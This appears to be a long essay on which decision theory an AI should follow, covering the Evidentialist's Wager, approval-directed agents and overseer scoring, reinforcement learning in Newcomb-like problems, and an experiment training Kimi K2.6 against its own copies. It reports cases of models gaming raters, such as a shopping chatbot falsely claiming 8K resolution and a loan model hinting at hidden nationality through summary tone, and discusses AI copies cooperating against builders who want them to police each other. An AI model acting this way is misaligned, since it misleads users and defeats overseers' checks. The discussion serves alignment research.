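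*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) gives another argument for hedging, which bears more directly on delegation. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that settles the dispute with arguments everyone will accept. CDT recommends keeping the $5 and taking both boxes, and EDT recommends keeping the $5 and taking one, so neither gives the agent a reason to find out which theory is correct. An AI that follows its favourite theory would therefore see no point in giving anything up to learn people's considered verdict, even if its builders meant it to defer to that verdict. An AI that weights the theories would give something up to learn the verdict first, as would the uncertain AI in Christiano's proposal.

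### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should usually follow EDT, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99 percent accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Under EDT, the expected number of lives saved is 9.9 for taking only the opaque box and 1.1 for taking both, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the opaque box. An agent with a 1 percent credence in EDT takes both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

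But the agent may not be the only one facing such a choice. If other agents reason in a similar way, its taking one box is evidence that they will too, and so will save more lives. EDT counts those lives, but CDT does not, because the agent's choice doesn't cause them to be saved. An agent with a 1 percent credence in EDT would take one box only if the stakes for EDT were 11.25 times higher. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 other agents would be enough, even if the agent's choice raised the probability that each of them takes one box by just one percentage point. They think there could easily be more, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

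Altruism matters because a selfish agent doesn't care what distant strangers receive. The correlations also have to be mostly positive. If most of the correlated agents tended to take two boxes when this one takes one, EDT would recommend two boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think an agent should expect others to be more like it than unlike it, unless it has reason to think it is special. They add that an exact balance between the two kinds, which would leave the choice to CDT, would be a striking coincidence.

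This argument also works with copies of an AI system in place of future generations. If the system has eleven exact copies facing the same choice, a 1 percent credence in EDT is enough for it to take one box. It can also have reason to cooperate with a copy without being altruistic. In the prisoner's dilemma for $1,000,000, cooperating is $999,000 better according to EDT and $1,000 worse according to CDT, so an agent that weights the theories by its credence in them cooperates once its credence in EDT exceeds 1 in 1,000. Builders who want copies of an AI to police each other therefore can't rely on the AI's belief that CDT is probably correct to stop the copies from cooperating.

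### Do the theories share a scale?

Weighting makes sense only if the agent can compare the stakes under different theories. This requirement is a serious problem for weighting moral theories. If one theory recommends pushing a man off a bridge to save five people and another forbids it, there is no obvious unit for comparing the five deaths with the wrong of pushing him. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends weighting for moral uncertainty, but only when the stakes can be compared.

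MacAskill and colleagues argue that the stakes of a choice can be compared across EDT and CDT because a decision theory does not tell an agent what to value. Both theories take the agent's values as given and average them over the possible outcomes, differing only in the probabilities they use as weights. A life saved or a dollar won therefore counts the same under each.

A critic might say that this choice of scale favours EDT, just as setting total and average utilitarianism equal in a world with one person favours total utilitarianism. In a world with a million people, total utilitarianism would then have a million times the stakes, and so would almost always win. MacAskill and colleagues reply that on their scale CDT can have the higher stakes. Suppose an agent can win $10,000 or $20,000 for a good charity, and its evil twin makes the same choice for half the money and gives its winnings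 to a charity that does equal harm. The twin cuts EDT's stakes to $4,800 but leaves CDT's at $10,000. So the scale doesn't guarantee that EDT wins. But MacAskill and colleagues also think such cases are rare, so their reply may not satisfy a critic who objects that EDT *nearly* always wins.

The scale is less obvious once UDT is included. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed on tails, paying $100 is simply a loss of $100 under CDT and EDT. Under UDT, the policy of paying is worth $4,950, but this is calculated from before the toss, when there was only a 50 percent chance of having to pay. If the agent uses that figure, it pays once its credence in UDT exceeds about 2 percent. But the agent could instead treat the $100 it is holding as worth the same under all three theories. The gain under UDT is then $9,900, and the agent pays once its credence exceeds 1 percent. The gap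 between the two scales grows as the observation becomes less likely, reaching a factor of a million for an observation that had a one-in-a-million chance. A parliament might be useful here, since its delegates can trade without a common unit, but someone must choose a bargaining rule and decide what happens if the delegates don't agree.

### Tiny credences and vast stakes

Weighting can also let a theory that is almost certainly wrong determine what the agent does. Yudkowsky asked whether the rule was vulnerable to *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost.

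In the termite letter, a theory that the agent gives little credence can decide its choice without astronomical stakes. Under EDT, refusing to pay the blackmailer $1,000 is $999,000 worse than paying, while under CDT it is $1,000 better. An agent that weights the two theories therefore pays once its credence in EDT exceeds 1 in 1,000. The same rule lets the agent collect the million from Newcomb's predictor, but here it makes the agent pay for good news that the payment does nothing to bring about. Suppose the agent adds FDT to its list, with credences of 50 percent in FDT, 45 percent in CDT and 5 percent in EDT. Refusing is better under FDT, but only by about $1,000. The agent still pays, because EDT contributes 0.05 × $999,000 = $49,950 in favour of paying, compared with about $950 against from the other two theories.

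In the discussion of wdmacaskill's post, MacAskill answered that someone who deals with Pascal's Mugging by limiting how much any outcome can count should also set a limit when weighing decision theories against each other. For example, the agent could cap the stakes under each theory at $10,000. With the credences above, it would refuse the blackmailer, since EDT contributes only $500 in favor of paying. It would still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because FDT and EDT together contribute $5,500 in favor of doing so and CDT contributes only $450 against. The cap works here because FDT recommends both taking one box and refusing to pay. If the agent considered only EDT and CDT, no cap could make it do both. Someone also has to choose the cap, and an opponent who knows it can adjust the offer accordingly.

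The problem is most extreme if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent, as several leading cosmological theories imply. MacAskill and colleagues extend the Wager to this case by comparing actions within a region around the agent and letting the region grow. The stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough to favor the action EDT recommends. They point out that the method can reverse its ranking when people's locations change but their welfare doesn't, which seems wrong, and that avoiding this leaves many infinite worlds impossible to compare. Under the weighting rule, a credence of one in a trillion in EDT could settle every such choice, which seems as much a reason to doubt the rule as to follow EDT.

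### Rules for choosing rules

The weighting rule is a kind of decision theory, and an agent can be unsure whether it is correct. The agent might have some credence in My Favourite Theory instead. To act on that uncertainty, the agent needs a rule for combining the two policies, but it may doubt that rule too, and so on without end.

The dispute between CDT and EDT can also recur in the choice of how to weight the two theories. MacAskill imagines that Sophie starts with a 51 percent credence in EDT and a 49 percent credence in CDT. She thinks that how typical people act in Newcomb cases is evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. Under EDT, one box saves 2 million lives and two boxes save 1 million. Under CDT, given her beliefs about what the boxes hold, one box saves 2 million and two boxes save 3 million. The causal version of the weighting rule uses her present credences,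 so one box scores 2, two boxes score 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, and she should take one box. The evidential version uses the credences she would have after each choice. Taking both boxes would raise her credence in CDT to 60 percent, so two boxes score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, one box still scores 2, and she should take both.

MacAskill's first reply to the regress is that every decision theory takes some of an agent's uncertainty into account and ignores the rest, so if that makes weighting arbitrary, CDT and EDT are arbitrary too. He also thinks the agent can often end the regress because the remaining rules agree, as the causal and evidential versions of weighting almost always do. If they never agree, he accepts that there may be no fact about which option is most rational, but an AI still has to do something.

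Philip Trammell, whose work MacAskill and colleagues cite, proved that under certain conditions the regress yields an answer, because the values at higher and higher levels converge on a single number, or *fixed point*. Consider a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent is equally confident in two rules. The first sets a gamble's value at its average outcome, and the second, more cautious rule sets it halfway between the average and the worst outcome. The gamble is worth 0.5 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. The agent is unsure which value is right, so it applies both rules to that uncertainty, then repeats the process.

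| Level | Average rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent can value the gamble at a third without deciding which rule is correct. The proof assumes that the agent considers finitely many rules, that each covers every case and responds smoothly to small changes, and that the same rule is correct at every level. When the rules disagree about an option, its final value must also lie strictly between the highest and lowest values they give.

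A rule that ranks options only by their worst outcome violates the last condition, because it never compromises. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent credence in such a rule at every level, and can choose between a 99 percent chance of 1 and a certain 0.0001. Each level reduces the value of the first option by 1 percent, so that value falls towards zero and the agent takes the 0.0001. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built uses a worst-case rule like this, so an AI might well give such rules some credence. Trammell's proof also excludes cases in which an action is evidence about the state of the world, so it does not settle what Sophie should do.

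One could also hold that at least one rule applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about it. An engineer can act on this view by installing a weighting rule without asking whether the AI accepts it, but the engineer still has to choose the rule. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers who want to avoid arbitrary choices about how an AI makes moral decisions face a similar regress, and that the existing ways of stopping it are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress about decision theories a major challenge and assume it has a solution. They therefore claim only that *if* an agent ought to hedge, it should generally act as EDT recommends.

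### What people still have to build in

An AI that hedges would avoid some of the mistakes that a CDT agent keeps when it rewrites itself. The agent that rewrote itself on Monday still took both boxes from the Sunday predictor. With a 1 percent credence in EDT and a rule for weighting the theories, it would have written code that takes one box from both predictors, because 1 percent is above the threshold of 1 in 800.

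But hedging works only with the theories on the AI's list. An agent that divides its credence between CDT and EDT will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after it sees tails, whatever the weights. Its builders must put UDT on the list or give the AI a way to add theories they left out.

The AI's builders must also supply starting credences, or a method for reaching them. With a 1 percent credence in EDT, the AI takes one box from the 90 percent accurate predictor, but with a 0.1 percent credence it takes both. Experience won't show which credence was better, so the AI would have to revise its credences in response to arguments, and its builders are also relying on it to judge those arguments well.

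The scale, any cap on the stakes, and where the regress stops can change the AI's choices too. An interim theory that ignored esoteric considerations, as Bostrom suggests, would probably exclude the distant agents in the Wager, but the builders would then be deciding which considerations are esoteric. They could let the AI revise any of these settings later, though the AI would use its current settings to judge whether a revision was an improvement.

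Giving EDT a credence of zero would stop the AI from paying in response to the termite letter because of EDT, but it would be very hard to undo, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability from zero. If people concluded after long reflection that EDT had been right, the AI could hear their arguments and still give the theory no weight.

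## When a human grades an AI's actions, whose decision theory does the AI follow?

Builders could avoid choosing an AI's decision theory, or a weighted list of theories, by making the AI seek high scores from a person, the *overseer*, who grades its actions. The overseer would then judge how the AI should treat predictors and copies. Christiano proposed such a design in his 2014 essay "Model-free decisions", now Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The design resembles the idea that an AI should do what people would favour after idealised reflection, but it is more practical because the overseer can be a real person with a few hours to think. In 2019, however, Oesterheld showed that the overseer's view of decision theory is sure to govern the AI's choices only if the overseer scores each action without seeing its results.

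### Acting on a predicted rating

In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this *approval-directed* behaviour. Hugh can oversee many such agents at once because they act on predictions of his ratings, so he seldom has to give one. If a program could answer questions in ordinary language, Arthur could ask it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 after a few hours' thought. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long reflection because Hugh's priorities are less likely to change.

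The design limits what Arthur can achieve, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, even if it could find better ones. Hugh can raise this limit by using computers, human assistants or other AI systems to help him judge.

Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Christiano suggests that Hugh's ratings should reflect how good or bad each outcome is. For example, Hugh could give 1 for crossing safely, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Arthur would then wait, because crossing would still have an expected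 rating of 0.99, which is lower than the 0.995 for waiting.

### Why Christiano wanted to score actions

Christiano worried about *lock-in*, meaning design decisions that an AI's builders could not later reverse. An AI with the wrong goals might never correct them, and he thought the same could be true of an AI with a bad decision theory or bad starting probabilities. An approval-directed agent commits its builders to much less. In an unforeseen situation, it does what the overseer would approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance how it should respond. It can also change how it makes decisions if the overseer would rate the change highly.

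This doesn't guarantee a good decision theory. An overseer who accepts CDT might approve the same dated rewrite that a CDT agent would choose for itself. But she can hear an argument against CDT and change her mind before she scores the next action.

The agent still needs some way to pick the action with the highest expected score, which seems to require a decision theory. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano replies that a poor internal theory has no obvious bad consequences, because the actions it recommended would get low scores. The theory could do harm only by causing irreversible trouble while the agent was still working out a single action. He considers a possible case in which someone runs many copies of the part of the AI that manages its memory and rewards them for forgetting a critical fact. He doesn't think this kind of extortion is a strong reason to study decision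 theory first.

### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld tested this idea with a causal diagram of an agent and its overseer. In the diagram, one part of the world's history influences the agent's action, and the action influences another part. In Newcomb's problem, the first part includes whatever the predictor learned about the agent, and the second includes the money the agent leaves with. The overseer may observe some of this history. She then calculates a score from the action, her observations and any private information, such as values she can't express in a form the agent could use.

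Oesterheld assumes that the score estimates U, a utility function that represents what the system's designers want. Let a be the action and o what the overseer observes. She can calculate the score in two ways:

- **Evidential scoring:** E[U | a, o], the utility she expects after learning that the agent took the action
- **Causal scoring:** E[U | do(a), o], the utility she expects if something had set the action from outside

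The agent faces a similar choice. If R is the score, an EDT agent maximises E[R | a] and a CDT agent maximises E[R | do(a)]. (Leaving the overseer's private information out of these formulas doesn't change the results.) The system therefore contains two decision theories, which may disagree. Oesterheld uses two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, to show which theory the agent's actions follow.

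#### When the overseer sees the payoff

Suppose the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has won. She then learns nothing more about U from which boxes it took, so both ways of scoring give the same number. For instance, if the agent has won $1,001,000, its score is 1,001,000 whichever theory she accepts.

For an EDT agent whose overseer uses causal scoring, the derivation has three steps:

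1. The agent averages the scores it might get, weighting each observation by its probability given the action: E[R | a] = Σ P(o | a) × E[U | do(a), o].
2. Since the observation makes the two ways of scoring equal, the agent can replace do(a) with a: E[R | a] = Σ P(o | a) × E[U | a, o].
3. The average of the estimates someone might hold after seeing new evidence equals their present estimate, so E[R | a] = E[U | a].

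The result is the quantity EDT maximises. The agent expects a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so it takes one, even though its overseer accepts CDT. A CDT agent would instead use P(o | do(a)) as the weights, which gives E[U | do(a)], so it would take both boxes even if its overseer accepted EDT.

#### When the overseer sees only the action

Suppose the money secretly goes towards the designers' goals, and the overseer learns only which boxes the agent took. Oesterheld notes that the overseer also learns only the agent's own choice when that choice is correlated with the choices of agents in distant parts of the universe, because no overseer could check what those agents did.

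Consider a CDT agent whose overseer uses evidential scoring. The contents of the box no longer affect the score, so the agent's past can influence the score only through the action. By one of Pearl's rules for causal diagrams, setting the action and observing it then lead to the same expected score:

E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a] = E[U | a]

The agent knows that taking one box *causes* a score of 900,000 and taking both causes a score of 101,000, so it takes one box while still following CDT. Conversely, an EDT agent takes both boxes if its overseer uses causal scoring. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two.

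The table shows all eight combinations.

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory that describes the result | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | CDT | EDT | CDT | Two boxes |
| Payoff | CDT | CDT | CDT | Two boxes |
| Payoff | EDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
| Payoff | EDT | CDT | EDT | One box |
| Action only | CDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
| Action only | CDT | CDT | CDT | Two boxes |
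| Action only | EDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
| Action only | EDT | CDT | CDT | Two boxes |

The agent follows its own decision theory whenever the overseer sees the payoff, and hers whenever she sees only the action. Christiano's reply about poor internal theories therefore works only when she doesn't see the payoff. When she does, a CDT agent gets exactly the score her accounting requires and never learns that she would have preferred it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

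Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer must have her assign scores before she observes anything new about the world. Christiano's 2014 essay is less strict and lists hindsight among the resources Hugh could use. But Oesterheld cites a later comment in which Christiano seems to consider it crucial that the overseer looks only at the action.

### The overseer who accepts CDT

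When an overseer who accepts CDT can't see the payoff, she has to estimate it from the agent's action. CDT and EDT agree about what to believe once the agent has acted, so her honest estimates are $900,000 if it took one box and $101,000 if it took both. But the agent will use her scores to choose, so reporting these estimates would teach it to take one box, which she considers irrational.

The overseer can teach the agent to take both boxes only by reporting numbers she doesn't believe. If she scores causally and assumes an even chance that the box is full, she gives 500,000 to an agent that takes one box and 501,000 to an agent that takes both, although she thinks the first has won $900,000 on average and the second $101,000. Oesterheld suggests that she may prefer to report such numbers, since an overseer's main purpose is arguably to make the agent choose well. An overseer who accepts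 EDT never faces this conflict, because she wants the agent to act on the estimate she believes.

The conflict may matter less during training. An overseer who expects predictors to examine the agent after training has a reason to reward one-boxing, the same reason an engineer who accepts CDT has to build a one-boxing machine. The conflict remains when the predictors made their predictions before she gave her scores.

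### What the result assumes

The overseer must know everything the AI knows. Suppose the AI has discovered that the predictor just tosses a coin, but an overseer who accepts EDT still thinks the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. If she sees only the AI's action, she will score taking one box higher, so the AI will take one box, even though both CDT and EDT would recommend taking two given what it knows. As with idealised reflection, the overseer doesn't have to know more than the AI. If the AI is looking for a diamond in one of two boxes, as in Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence. But this becomes difficult if the AI has read far more than she has.

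Oesterheld also assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and knows what the overseer will see, and he doesn't consider how it learns either. This matters because an approval-directed agent usually acts on its prediction of the overseer's score, so her decision theory can govern its choices only if the agent has understood that theory correctly. In a comment on an Arbital essay, Christiano reports a related objection from Yudkowsky. A program that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but be wrong about their utilities or their decision theory. It might then kill its users because it wrongly predicts that they would approve.

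Christiano isn't impressed by this objection, because he thinks it is easy to predict that people won't endorse actions that leave them dead. That is a good reply for extreme actions, but it is less reassuring for blackmail or Newcomb's problem, where thoughtful people disagree and a mistaken prediction would not look absurd to anyone checking it.

The proofs cover single decisions, whereas AI systems usually take many actions in sequence. Choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision, but the best policy can differ from the best individual acts, as in counterfactual mugging, and Oesterheld sets this problem aside. He also considers only agents and overseers that follow CDT or EDT. He expects the results to extend easily to theories that change the causal diagram or the probabilities, but not to theories that don't calculate an expected utility, because the step in the proofs that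 averages over future estimates would no longer work.

The analysis also excludes purely logical dependence, such as the link between two copies of a program. This gap is important for AI systems because they are easy to copy. Even someone who knows all of the program's code will expect the copies to make the same choice, and an ordinary causal diagram can't represent this dependence. One solution is to add the output of their shared algorithm to the diagram as a common cause of both choices, as Yudkowsky does in timeless decision theory. Oesterheld's proofs then apply directly. Another solution is to add non-causal links to the diagram, which would require a new version of CDT and new proofs, though Oesterheld expects similar results.

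An overseer doesn't have to score by expected utility. She could give a high score for taking one box only because she has a rule that favours it. If she saw only the action, the agent would follow her rule, but neither CDT nor EDT would explain her scores.

### What it costs to ignore results

Oesterheld notes that an overseer scores actions less accurately when she doesn't look at their results, and that this may slow the agent's learning. Later experiments on training language models give some idea of how large these drawbacks are, although they did not involve Newcomb-like problems.

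Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers played by another language model, which also rated the advice. When the rater gave its ratings right after the conversation, they rose during training, but the value of the shoppers' purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When the rater first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, both the ratings and the value of the purchases rose. The researchers also found an improvement in a study with human users.

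Grading with hindsight can create a different problem. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarize loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan using only the summary. They designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits earlier actions for later rewards, taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It did not learn this when each step earned only its own score and that score did not depend on results. But the hints returned when the researchers scored a summary by having a fixed model make the loan decision and checking the result.

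Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim to their own method. They exclude results from the score to stop models from learning harmful strategies that people can't recognise, whereas Oesterheld's reason for excluding them is to keep the overseer in charge of decision theory. Both aims are undermined if results influence the score indirectly.

The restriction can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move that baffled top Go players but later proved brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have scored it badly. They therefore advised against using their method on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. But ignoring results doesn't always make a system worse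 at its real task. In a programming test where the model wrote some of the tests for its own code, ordinary training produced higher measured scores but worse programs than the restricted training did.

An overseer can also be misled about results she only imagines. Filan (2025) raised this objection, which he credited to Richard Ngo, in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer scores its first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. She may imagine a bestseller without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Her score would then reward the AI for planning the propaganda, even though she gave it before the rest of the book existed.

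Simulating an action's results so that a human can grade it with hindsight can require choosing a decision theory for the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation has to fill the opaque box somehow. If it treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the predictor did, the agent will learn to take one box, and if it fills the box without regard to the choice, the agent will learn to take both. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the simulated world independent of what the chatbot said, so that the chatbot can't distort it. This is sensible for shopping advice, but in Newcomb's problem it would amount to choosing CDT.

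### When the overseer sees some of the results

Most real overseers will learn something from both the action and its results. Oesterheld concludes that designers must then align the agent's decision theory with the overseer's. A simple extension of his example shows why. Suppose the overseer sees the payoff with probability q and otherwise sees only the action. The agent knows this but can't tell which case will occur.

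If the agent follows CDT and the overseer follows EDT, the expected score for one box exceeds the score for two by

(1 − q) × 799,000 − q × 1,000

so the agent takes one box unless the overseer sees the payoff more than 99.875 percent of the time. If the agent follows EDT and the overseer follows CDT, it takes one box as long as she sees the payoff more than 0.125 percent of the time, or once in 800 cases. This is the same threshold that applied to an agent that hedged between the theories. Here, however, the weights come from how often someone checks the results, which has nothing to do with how plausible either theory is.

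The mixture can also make the agent exploitable in ways its builders didn't expect. With an EDT overseer, a CDT agent that received the termite letter would pay the blackmailer unless the overseer was more than 99.9 percent likely to find out whether the house had termites. This would defeat the purpose of choosing CDT to avoid paying for good news. If the agent and the overseer followed the same theory, q would make no difference in either case.

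Overseers may not realise which theory their scores reflect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use a prediction market to judge how useful an action would be. If bets on an action's results count only when the agent takes that action, the price will tend to estimate E[U | a]. An overseer who accepted CDT but relied on these prices would therefore be using evidential scoring. She could correct this once she noticed it, but to match her theory to the agent's, she would also need to know which theory the agent follows, and its developers may never have chosen one.

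## Which decision theory does training give a model when nobody chooses one?

Even when developers don't choose a decision theory, they choose a training method, and some methods favour causal reasoning. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, gets a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Oesterheld's analysis of overseers started with an agent that already followed CDT or EDT. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, examines what a program learns to do when outcomes depend on its habits as well as its individual actions.

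### Learning in a world that reacts to habits

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. If it has far fewer accidents on careful days and arrives only a little later, careful driving looks better. But once many of these cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn to cut in front of them, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of a careful *action*, but the manufacturer needed to know the effect of a careful *policy*, which includes how often the car makes each choice.

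The programs in the paper are *value-based* learners. Such a program estimates how much each action earns and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries the others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the program's policy but not what it will do on a given occasion. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, so the expected rewards are:

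- One box: 10p
- Two boxes: 10p + 5
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 each time. But however often the predictor fills the opaque box, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Suppose the program starts by taking one box 90 percent of the time. It estimates that one box earns 9 on average and two boxes earn 14, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both estimates fall but stay 5 apart. The program ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, although it averaged 9.5 at the start. It doesn't return to its earlier policy because it only compares the two actions with each other, not its present policy with past ones.

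This is the comparison CDT makes, even though the program has no beliefs about causes. Its occasional random choices work like the randomised experiment that would measure the causal quantity in Newcomb's problem.

Bell and colleagues prove a more general result. If a value-based learner keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent has that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the two players form a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Defection is therefore the only ratifiable policy in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

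The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor foresaw each actual choice with 90 percent accuracy, including the random ones, the learner would earn more on average by taking one box and would learn to do so. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's code may know how likely each choice is without knowing which one it will make. The result also depends on exploration, because a program that stops trying the second box can go on taking only one without finding out what the second would add.

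Sometimes the only ratifiable policy is also the best one. In Death in Damascus with free travel, that policy is to pick each city half the time. But a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare random trials, can't settle on an even split. In some other games, learners seem never to settle. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, the learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

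Other training methods would give different results. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, so they would take one box here. The proofs in the 2021 paper cover only simple value-based learners. Developers commonly train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust how likely a program is to produce each response, but Bell and colleagues leave those methods to later work.

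### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

In 2026, researchers used a method of this kind to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. A player that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its copy 2, while defecting changes neither score. Each player therefore gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled a group of 16 responses and scored each one by its choice's average payoff against the other 15. They then made above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If Kimi cooperates 90 percent of the time, a cooperator in a large group can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points, and a defector can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The group average is 0.9, so training makes Kimi more likely to defect.

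| Share that cooperates | Cooperator's expected score | Defector's expected score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The defector is always 1 point ahead, so training keeps pushing Kimi towards defection while the group's average falls to zero. A method that compared whole versions of the model would select the version that cooperates 90 percent of the time over the one that cooperates 10 percent of the time, because the first scores higher.

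The researchers used 32 prompts and trained until the model's behaviour settled, which took 70 steps. In one prompt, two market stalls each decided whether to keep or cut their prices. In another, Kimi and its copy each wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. Some prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

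In the early published example of Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls, Kimi decided to hold prices because its copy would reach the same conclusion. At step 70, it again recognized the other vendor as the same model, but reasoned that slashing prices was better whatever the other vendor did and that its choice couldn't influence one made at the same time.

The change extended beyond the games. When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training. They also used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. DTBench has 407 *capability questions*, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, and 130 *attitude questions*, which ask what the model itself favours (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Epoch AI, a research organisation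 that also publishes DTBench results, notes that the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers.

On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, another 7 involved a predictor, and the rest included games with several parties and abstract questions about the theories. Kimi still answered just under 90 percent of the capability questions correctly, so the shift wasn't just a loss of knowledge about what the theories recommend.

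Kimi's new view depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when they asked whether LessWrong, the internet forum where UDT and much of FDT developed, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no every time, before and after training. Its reasoning showed that mentioning the forum led it to favour cooperation again.

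#### When EDT also recommends defecting

A model that defects against a copy of itself could be following EDT rather than CDT. Two samples from the same model can differ because its text generation is partly random. If a model knows that it cooperates in exactly 90 percent of samples, its choice this time gives it no new evidence about what its copy will do, so EDT also recommends defecting. If it knows only that it either always cooperates or always defects, its choice reveals what the copy will do, so EDT recommends cooperating.

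Between these extremes, EDT's advice depends on how uncertain the model is about its own habits. Suppose it thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it cooperates, it should think there is a two-thirds chance that its copy does too, and if it defects, a one-third chance. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so it should defect. Because EDT can recommend either move, Kimi's answers to the more abstract questions are important evidence that training changed its attitudes as well as its play.

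#### How far the result extends

The researchers say they have shown only that this effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it as easily as they could, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar pressure might arise when developers train many agents to work or compete together. Developers could do far more of that training, but it might push models towards causal reasoning much more weakly and less consistently. The researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect. They also say that training a model to have the attitudes its developers want might easily override the effect.

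One countermeasure would be to teach the model to choose the policy it would want every copy in the same situation to follow. If defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points, that policy is always to cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if it earns 4 points, the best shared policy is to cooperate only 75 percent of the time, because the pair gets 3 points in total when one copy defects and the other cooperates, compared with 2 when both cooperate. By the same arithmetic, the best shared policy in the prompts that offered 10 points is to cooperate about 56 percent of the time. A model following that policy would sometimes defect, and training would reinforce those defections until it always defected.

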